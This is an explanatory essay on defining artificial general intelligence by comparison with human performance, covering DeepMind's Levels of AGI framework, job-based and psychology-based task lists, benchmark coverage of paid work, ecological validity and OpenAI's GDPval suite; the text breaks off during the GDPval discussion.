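# Defining AGI by Comparison with Human Performance: Which Tasks, How Many, and Whether Passing Them Shows Generality

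## What it means to define AGI by comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an AI system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single job like playing chess or filtering spam. There is no agreed definition, but most of the well-known ones compare the system with people. Google DeepMind describes AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents both alongside a remark from Microsoft that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance at *all* tasks.

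Checking sentences like these requires a set of tasks, a group of people to compare with, and a rule for what counts as passing. None of the three wordings specifies them.

### Constructs, tests and suites

Psychologists use the word *construct* for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as fear or intelligence. To study a construct, a researcher needs an *operational definition*, which states what to measure and what result counts for the term to apply. For example, someone studying fear might count a person as afraid when heart rate and sweating rise by a set amount. In 1927 the physicist P. W. Bridgman went further and held that a concept means nothing beyond the operations that measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes this statement as drastic. People who test AI systems mostly treat the measurement as a proxy for the property,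 though it can be a poor one.

In AI, the usual instrument is a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the score counts answers that exactly match the key. A benchmark's *construct validity* is the extent to which its score supports a claim about the construct. Students sit AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, and its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict how well a language model will handle large numbers, which weakens the exam's validity as a test of the model's mathematics. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that people care whether a system can do mathematics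 because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and that a score on one test interests them only as evidence of that ability.

A claim about general intelligence needs more than one benchmark. A *test suite* is a collection of tasks or benchmarks used together to judge one system. It is always a sample of the *task universe*, which is all the tasks that the definition is about. Similarly, a driving test uses half an hour on a few local streets to judge how a candidate will drive on every road they ever use.

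Early operational definitions of AGI often relied on a single test. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, lists several. One requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee. Another requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The most demanding, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, requires a system that can do the economically important jobs that people do. MIRI suggests giving the system the vocational exam for each job, which amounts to a test suite.

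The move away from single tests follows earlier predictions about computer chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a grandmaster-strength program to be close to machine "ultra-intelligence". This was a natural expectation, because any person who plays chess at that level can also hold a conversation and cook dinner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else of interest.

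### Performance and generality

The chess case shows why performance and generality need to be measured separately. *Performance* is how well a system does a given task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated level of performance. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive, so its performance is superhuman, but it has almost no generality. By contrast, the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would attempt an essay, a recipe, a translation or a piece of code. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes it as clearly general in some meaningful way, though below human level in most respects. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives examples of the other two combinations, a bad chess program, which is narrow and weak, and an AGI, which would be general and strong.

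The two measures are not fully independent, because a system's generality depends on the performance level the tester requires. The first ChatGPT could make a passable attempt at an enormous range of tasks but could do only a handful to a professional standard.

"Generality" also has several meanings. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight, including variety of tasks, the capacity to learn any task through training, and success on data unlike the training data, and they complain that most papers never choose one. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs into one system. It might cover a long list of tasks and still be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another, so MIRI would not call it generally intelligent. Anyone who agrees will want a definition that requires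 learning as well as coverage of many tasks.

### From the human brain to "cognitive tasks"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for machines that would match or outdo the brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. Complexity and speed describe how the machine is built, but Gubrud put more weight on whether it could replace people in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. It would not need to imitate the brain or be conscious.

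The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates the suggestion to 2001, but Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the term's appeal to a reaction against projects like Deep Blue, which some researchers thought had lost sight of the field's original goal.

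The book defined AGI without comparing it with people. Its definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown when the system's makers built it. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, a theoretical paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter, also makes no comparison with people and ties intelligence to an agent's ability to succeed across a wide range of environments. A comparison with people is easier to picture than either definition, and people are available to take the tests.

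The version that spread among computer scientists was simpler. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Cognitive" here means non-physical, so the system needs no robot body. They note that this leaves two questions open, "what tasks?" and "which people?" Most adults can follow the plot of a film and plan a holiday, but few can prove a theorem or draft a merger agreement, and the definition leaves unclear whether these rarer skills count. *Pathways to AGI* points out that the comparison could be with the best human at each task, a random human, an average over humanity, or many people working together.

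Legg's later wording shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. He described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objected that this subtly redefined a term the two had discussed in public only the year before. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, concluding that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theoretical definition, because there is no standard set of tasks and no fixed comparison group. That seems right about a definition in the mathematical sense, but people can still choose the tasks and the comparison group openly and report the results, as they do when examining people.

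AGI needs a specific definition for practical reasons. Nobody can score a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year without knowing what would count. Toner notes that serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. Governments mention AGI in strategies and policies, and Scientific American reports Mitchell's warning that changing the definition could change how those policies apply. The definition also matters in business contracts and lawsuits. According to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*, a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, and definitions of the term appear in the court filings between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Developers and regulators also need common terms for comparing models. Toner argues that the differences between definitions mattered little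 while people expected AI to improve evenly, because one system would then have met all of them at about the same time. Actual systems are very strong on some tasks and very weak on others, so they can satisfy one definition years before another.

### The "Levels of AGI" framework

The 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, is the standard attempt to make the comparison usable for testing. The team began with nine earlier definitions and related proposals. In one, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth must come with reliability, so a model that writes code or does mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in the sense that matters. Their framework therefore grades performance in levels and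 applies each level separately to narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
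| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none; this would be "artificial superintelligence" |

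A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as about nine in ten of the comparison group. From Level 2 upward, that group includes only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system with literate, fluent English speakers. A calculator is at Level 0, however fast it is, because it is not AI. The framework's example of superhuman narrow AI is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

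A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) later described a level as a floor with spikes of higher ability rising above it. This image is helpful but a little generous, because a system only has to reach the level on most tasks, and a Competent AGI could still be hopeless at a minority of the things people do.

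Morris and colleagues also place older definitions on the scale, with the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim at Emerging, Legg's cognitive-tasks definition at Competent, and OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Some disagreements over whether AGI has arrived are therefore about which level should be called AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the levels to grade AI agents, and Burnell and colleagues present their testing plan as a continuation of the scheme.

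Six principles lie behind the grid:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever process produces the result.
2. Count both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks concern a system's management of its own thinking, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of that job.
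5. Test with tasks that resemble real ones that people value, a quality that psychologists call ecological validity.
6. Mark out a path with several levels instead of a single finish line.

The first principle matters most for testing because it makes behaviour sufficient evidence. Morris and colleagues agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They prefer the second question because it is easier to measure and more important for judging a system's effects. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, so a definition that required it would be unusable for now. Morris and colleagues also see no reason to require a brain-like design, since the networks behind modern language models perform well without learning as people do. However, they allow that better tools for examining a network's inner workings might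 one day justify measuring how a system works.

Mitchell observes that a machine's score on the SAT or the bar exam may come from repeating its training data, and that the machine may lack abilities that a person with the same score would have. If AGI is defined by behaviour alone, the only way to address these concerns is to choose better tasks.

### Three questions the framework leaves open

Morris and colleagues did not choose any tasks because they thought the choice was too complex, and depended too much on views from other organisations and disciplines, for one paper to settle. Their percentiles specify how well a system must do, but they leave open which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory.

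They suggest that a test suite should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and that testers should keep adding to it, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high proportion of the tasks, probably short of 100%, but they decline to name a figure. They think metacognitive tasks, above all learning new skills, might be compulsory, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

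Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 92 tasks out of 100, and learning an unfamiliar skill is among the eight it fails. It counts as a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 90%, but not if it is 95%. If the definition requires the ability to learn new skills, the system fails at either mark. If a critic then adds 20 reasonable tasks and the system fails them all, its pass rate drops to 77%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the practical problem that the party claiming to have built an AGI also picks the tasks.

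## Deciding which tasks the definition is about

A test suite samples a larger set of tasks, so anyone testing for AGI has to say what that set contains before picking the tests. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify that set, and it isn't obvious how to count cognitive tasks, since preparing a tax return could be one task or forty.

A definition of AGI can draw its tasks from government records of what people do for pay, or from psychologists' catalogues of the mental abilities people use in whatever they do. The two sources lead to quite different tests.

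### Paid work

Nilsson proposed the employment test in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The employment test measures progress by the fraction of people's jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs, reprinted in *robo habilis*, a post from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, includes financial examiner, paralegal and computer programmer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a public listing that had more than 1,500 entries according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied, "Just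 what do you think human-level AI means?"

Nilsson later relaxed the test to require only that a machine be able to do a job, whether or not anyone uses it for that. MIRI explains that this was partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. The abstract of Nilsson's 2005 article, which Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, argues for building "educable" systems that people can teach rather than a special-purpose system for each job. The fraction-of-jobs measure does not capture this preference, because a thousand narrow programs bundled together would score as well as one system that had learned a thousand jobs.

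MIRI also calls the test a bit "unfair", since probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. MIRI defends the test by arguing that an unusually able person could pass nearly any one of these exams after a lifetime of training for it, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should reach that level much faster.

OpenAI also chose paid work, or something close to it. Its charter requires the system to outperform people, not just match them, at "most economically valuable work". The charter does not list this work, and leaves open whether manual labour counts or whether unpaid childcare is "economically valuable". The answer matters because OpenAI also promised in the charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's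 mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

Even with an agreed list of jobs, "most" is ambiguous because it can be measured by workers or by wages. Imagine an economy with 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 managers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms all the managers and none of the care workers outperforms 40% of the workforce, but those managers earn $4 million of the $5.8 million in total wages, or 69%. The system is therefore an AGI only if "most" is measured by wages.

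The modern equivalent of Nilsson's list is O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), version 30.2 contains 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, such as accountants preparing adjusting journal entries. O\*NET also sorts work into 41 general activities that recur across many jobs, such as "Getting Information" or "Assisting and Caring for Others".

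An inventory of this kind was compiled to describe human work, so it does not favour tasks that current models happen to do well. Labour statistics cover the same occupations, so a tester can weight them by number of workers or by wages and show how each choice affects the result. Every job on the list is also paid, which is fairly good evidence that the work matters to someone.

If a definition covers only cognitive tasks, a tester must exclude the physical ones, but the two kinds can be hard to separate. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that a task may look suitable for AI and still depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for serious consequences. For example, a home health aide who notices that a client has stopped eating is doing cognitive work, but the aide has to be in the client's home to do it.

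The inventory also leaves out unpaid work, and no weighting of the listed jobs can correct for that. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Nilsson's test for counting conspicuous, paid jobs and ignoring the unpaid labour that people contribute to digital systems. The test also ignores raising one's own children, consoling a friend, and writing songs without pay. Nannies and musicians are on the list, so some of the abilities involved are included, but weighting by wages would make them count for very little.

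New kinds of work are missing too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) lists changes in an occupation's tasks among O\*NET's limits, since some tasks become obsolete and others emerge. No inventory from 1990 would have included managing a company's social media accounts, but many people working then later learned to do it. A test drawn from today's jobs can miss that ability to move into new work, which was much of what Nilsson wanted from an educable system.

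### How much of that work benchmarks cover

If AGI means doing people's jobs, a test suite should sample those jobs in reasonable proportion. Current benchmarks are far from doing this. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, for AI agents (systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser). They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET's job families and work activities. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

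The benchmark tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment, and most of those tasks are programming. Software's inability to do physical work explains only part of this. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%, while architecture and engineering is 71% digital and makes up 0.7%. The benchmarks also include very little interaction with other people. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters to it.

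Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience. Benchmark builders favour tasks that they can describe in a paragraph and mark automatically. Programming tasks fit because tests can check the code, but there is no answer key for judging whether a manager handled a reorganisation well.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does not widen the range of work a benchmark tests. SWE-bench has 2,294 software repair problems and touches 13% of the job families, while GDPval, OpenAI's set of work assignments, touches 48% with only 220 tasks. All 43 benchmarks together touch 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the work activities.

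The second of those totals overstates coverage, because an activity counts as covered if it has just one matching example. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps a different set of 452 public benchmarks and finds that they cover 24 of the 41 activities. The other 17, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark. Some of the 24 are matched only loosely. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is the bar exam for lawyers. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21, but they include general-knowledge quizzes such as MMLU, and knowing which drug treats a condition is a small part of looking after a patient.

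The pattern is similar within individual occupations. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 on questions relevant to economists, but those questions cover only 2 of the 10 work activities that make up an economist's job. The questions relevant to survey researchers cover only 1 of 11. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that AI had nearly mastered both professions.

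These findings are a problem for claims that rest on existing suites, but much less of a problem for using paid work as the task universe. They show the main advantage of using paid work, which is that an independent list of tasks shows which ones a suite leaves out. *Working with AI* (2025) instead classifies real conversations with AI systems by O\*NET activity. This is useful for seeing where AI already helps, but it would make a poor task universe because people seldom bring a system work they know it can't do.

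### Theories of the human mind

The alternative is to list what a mind can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Psychologists have worked on such lists since the early twentieth century. Adams and colleagues trace the history from Charles Spearman, who proposed a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, in 1904, and from the scale that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made for French schoolchildren in 1905. Later psychologists doubted that one number was enough, because two people with the same total can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

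Factor analysis is the main statistical tool for sorting this out. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, reading, mental rotation and paper folding. If the people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at reading, and rotation goes with folding in the same way, while the links across the two pairs are weak, then a psychologist can explain the scores with two hidden abilities, one verbal and one spatial. For a single hidden ability, or factor, the model is:

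*score on a test = loading × the person's level on the factor + a remainder*

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the remainder covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Analysts start with the correlations and work backwards to the loadings, adding factors until they account for most of the pattern of correlations. The factors usually correlate with one another, and running the procedure again on them produces a more general factor.

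Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, came out of roughly a century of this work. It is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it the best-validated model of human intelligence and says that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow its structure, explicitly or not. Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, helped develop the theory. The paper also cites published criticism of it.

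One rival to CHC is Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which lists eight, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence. Adams and colleagues preferred theories of child development and organized their roadmap by developmental stages. They thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible because human intelligence is so varied. Two groups have since tried to build something close to such a measure.

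Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and use ten domains from CHC to specify what that covers. They divide each domain into narrower abilities and give sample tests. To test accuracy of recall, a tester might ask for Napoleon's key strategy in the South African campaign, and the system should point out that there was no such campaign. To test theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, the tester describes Mary picking up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walking to the till, and the system must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. To test long-term memory, a user asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft that they shared the day before. These samples only illustrate the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let testers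 use the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't pass by training on one fixed set of questions.

Burnell and colleagues, the DeepMind team, drew on a wider range of research that includes brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Their list has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, that combine the others. They also set conditions for the tasks that test each faculty:

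- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- The questions should be private, so that a system cannot have seen them in training.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- Difficulty should range from things that people find easy to the limits of what people can do.
- Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

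### The two lists side by side

The lists divide the mind differently, so the matches below are approximate.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Closest match in Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory (knowledge of the world) |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving; executive functions such as planning |
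| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception; generation |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation |
| Speed | No faculty; measured alongside all of them |
| No domain of its own | Attention |
| No domain of its own | Metacognition |
| Spread over three domains | Social cognition |

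Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a full domain and test it in ten ways, including drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car must spot hazards in time to react, but they point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This seems a good reason to measure speed separately, because otherwise a company could raise its model's measured intelligence by moving the model to faster chips.

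Metacognition is the more serious omission, because Morris and colleagues thought that metacognitive tasks might be required for AGI. The Napoleon question touches on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can learn new material. But they don't test whether a system knows how far to trust its own answers, or whether it notices an error halfway through a task and changes course. Burnell and colleagues include both of these abilities.

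Hendrycks and colleagues defend their handling of social skills by noting where their list includes them: empathy under common sense, reading faces under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. These are all ways of understanding people, and a system could score full marks on the whole list without ever having negotiated anything. Burnell and colleagues also want a system to deal with people. They list cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and note that the last two could count as harmful.

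Good tests for much of this do not exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Wang and colleagues, starting from jobs, had also found a shortage of tasks that involve other people, so both approaches show a gap in current testing of social abilities.

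### Whether human abilities are the right parts

The main objection to borrowing from psychology is that psychologists built their tests for people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, observes that human tests are meant to tell people apart or to judge their fitness for a task, and that they are designed on the assumption that anyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. Factor analysis makes this worse because it finds abilities by looking at how scores vary from person to person, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard, so no intelligence test for adults includes a question about it, but a machine might not know it. Speed at sums, on the other hand, varies enough between people to have a place in CHC, but it doesn't make a calculator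 any more general.

We may also be able to infer less from an AI model's score than from a person's. A person who reasons well on a test will probably reason well at work, because in people these abilities go together. AI models' scores on different tests also go together, but possibly for a different reason. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that models' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. MIRI anticipated something similar in 2013 with its imaginary "Kludge AI", the bundle of narrow programs. Given more hardware, the bundle would improve at many things at once, so its scores would correlate much as people's do, even though it had no general intelligence.

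Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence available to copy. They also argue that testing basic abilities one at a time exposes weaknesses that a system's strengths would otherwise hide. A model that cannot form lasting memories may compensate with a very long context window (the text it can take in at once) and look capable until a job runs for weeks. Their list also adds common-sense questions to the CHC abilities. Nearly every adult would pass these questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and they partly cover what human tests leave out.

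Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind think it likely that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. They did not rely only on differences between people, so their taxonomy includes things almost everyone can do, such as recognising objects and knowing that objects persist when out of sight. They also adapted it for machines. Long-term and short-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, by contrast, are kinds of memory taken from a scheme of human abilities. DeepMind's approach looks better here, because if a system with a very large context window could keep track of a project for a year, it is hard to see why lacking a human-style memory store should count against it.

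These replies address the worry that the lists are incomplete better than they address whether a system with the listed abilities could do everything else people do. People who have all ten abilities can usually learn to run a shop or plan a wedding. Whether a machine that passes all ten sets of tests could do the same is an empirical question. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the importance of their faculties a hypothesis and asking for studies that link each one to performance on practical tasks. Until those studies exist, a strong result on a psychological test suite supports the claim that a system has the listed abilities, but only weakly supports the claim that it can do what people do with them.

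Testing on jobs avoids that step, at least for the jobs tested. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a criterion because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. This is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did with a figure of $100 billion, but it doesn't apply to the charter's definition, since no iPhone outperforms people at most work. A better reason to keep using psychological tests is that job tests show that a system failed but not why, and they can't cover work that doesn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

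### Choosing tasks as a choice of values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against treating the goals of AGI research as purely technical when they also involve political, social and ethical choices. This warning applies to both approaches. For test suites, it means that whoever picks the tasks decides which human activities count as intelligence, and may do so without admitting it.

Weighting jobs by wages makes one manager count as much as several care workers. Requiring deception treats it as an accomplishment, while leaving it out implies that a general intelligence can do without it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. Their sample general-knowledge questions cover the president of the United States and the goals of the American civil rights movement.

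The categories in the psychological lists come from factor analysis of test data, not from a vote, as a defender of the lists could point out. But factor analysis can find factors only among the tests that somebody chose to give, and Binet and Simon's were for schoolchildren. If psychologists had spent the century testing people on calming a frightened animal or judging when a guest wants to leave, the broad abilities might look different.

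The results aren't arbitrary just because values influence the choice of tasks. Statisticians who measure inflation also have to choose a basket of goods, and weighting it by total spending gives richer households more influence. People rightly argue about the basket, but once it is fixed, the change in its price is a matter of fact. Similarly, deciding whether negotiation belongs in the definition of AGI involves values, but we can then test whether a given system can negotiate.

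The argument from values is most damaging when reasonable task lists, such as those based on wages, employment, CHC and DeepMind's faculties, lead to different conclusions about the same uneven system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals specifically, accept that there are several, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This is sensible advice for research, and a lab can report results on four lists as easily as on one. It is less helpful when a contract depends on whether AGI exists, because the parties need a single answer and so have to agree on a list beforehand.

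## Choosing tasks that resemble real life

Even with an agreed list of jobs or abilities, someone has to write the tasks. To test bookkeeping, a tester could set a multiple-choice question about depreciation or hand over a box of a shop's receipts. Morris and colleagues ask for tasks with "ecological validity", which usually means that a test should be realistic. The phrase has had other meanings too, and a task can satisfy one but not another.

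### What "ecological validity" means

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" to describe cues rather than experiments. People can't directly perceive much of what they want to know, so they rely on cues, and a cue's ecological validity is how strongly it correlates with what they want to know. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* uses the example of guessing a stranger's age, where grey hair is a useful cue because it tends to go with age. How much an observer relies on a cue is a separate matter, since someone might judge age mainly by clothes even if clothes are a poor guide.

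Brunswik also wanted psychologists to use "representative design", which means specifying the range of situations they care about and sampling from it, as they would sample people from a population. Psychologists who want to draw conclusions about all adults take care to sample adults, but they then test them in a few hand-picked situations and draw conclusions about situations in general. *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) reports that Brunswik called this a double standard.

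Sampling matters because hand-picked cases can break real-world connections. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies this to apps that tell people whether to see a doctor about their symptoms. For example, older people have a higher risk of certain diseases, but that connection disappears if a tester invents cases that combine every age with every disease equally often. People may then make different decisions about the invented cases than about real ones.

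Later psychologists conflated the two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that researchers seldom define the term and often use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. The dispute over whether experiments should resemble everyday life is older than the term. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified anything in particular that was wrong with the situations he called unnatural.

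Holleman and colleagues think researchers should stop talking about the "real world" and name the situation they mean. For example, they would replace studies of "real-world social attention" with studies of how people attend to each other while baking a cake together or sitting in a waiting room. The same advice applies to AI, because the claim "this system prepares a small shop's tax return from scanned receipts" is much easier to check than "this system does real-world accounting."

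Morris and colleagues add another meaning to "real life" by requiring that people *value* the tasks, and they include social and artistic value as well as economic value. They accept that this may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system can do a bookkeeper's job, and considers three tasks:

| Task | Good cue to ability at the job? | Sampled from the job? | Looks like the job? | Valued? |
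|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question on depreciation | Perhaps, if scores track later performance | No | No | Hardly, for its own sake |
| Year-end accounts for an invented bakery, with realistic files | Unknown until someone checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| A random half-hour from a bookkeeper's week, which turns out to go on a report nobody reads | Weak on its own | Yes | Yes | No |

The exam question looks nothing like the job, but it could still have high ecological validity in Brunswik's original sense if people who answer it well also keep good books. That correlation would also have to hold for AI systems, and it may not hold for one trained on thousands of exam papers. The bakery file resembles the job and matters to someone, but a person chose it, probably because it makes a tidy assignment. Only the random half-hour satisfies Brunswik's sampling rule, but the work in it is so minor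 that nobody would miss it. A suite of such half-hours would still show how much of the week a system could handle.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known attempt to build a suite from realistic work files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. This gave them 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering.

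Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, other experts from the same occupation ranked the unlabeled finished products.

In 2025 the graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

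GDPval does well on realism and value. Experts in each occupation gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were. But the tasks don't reflect a whole working week, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on confidential personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Most office jobs involve at least one of these every day.

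The requests also include everything a system needs to know, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. To see how much this mattered, the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

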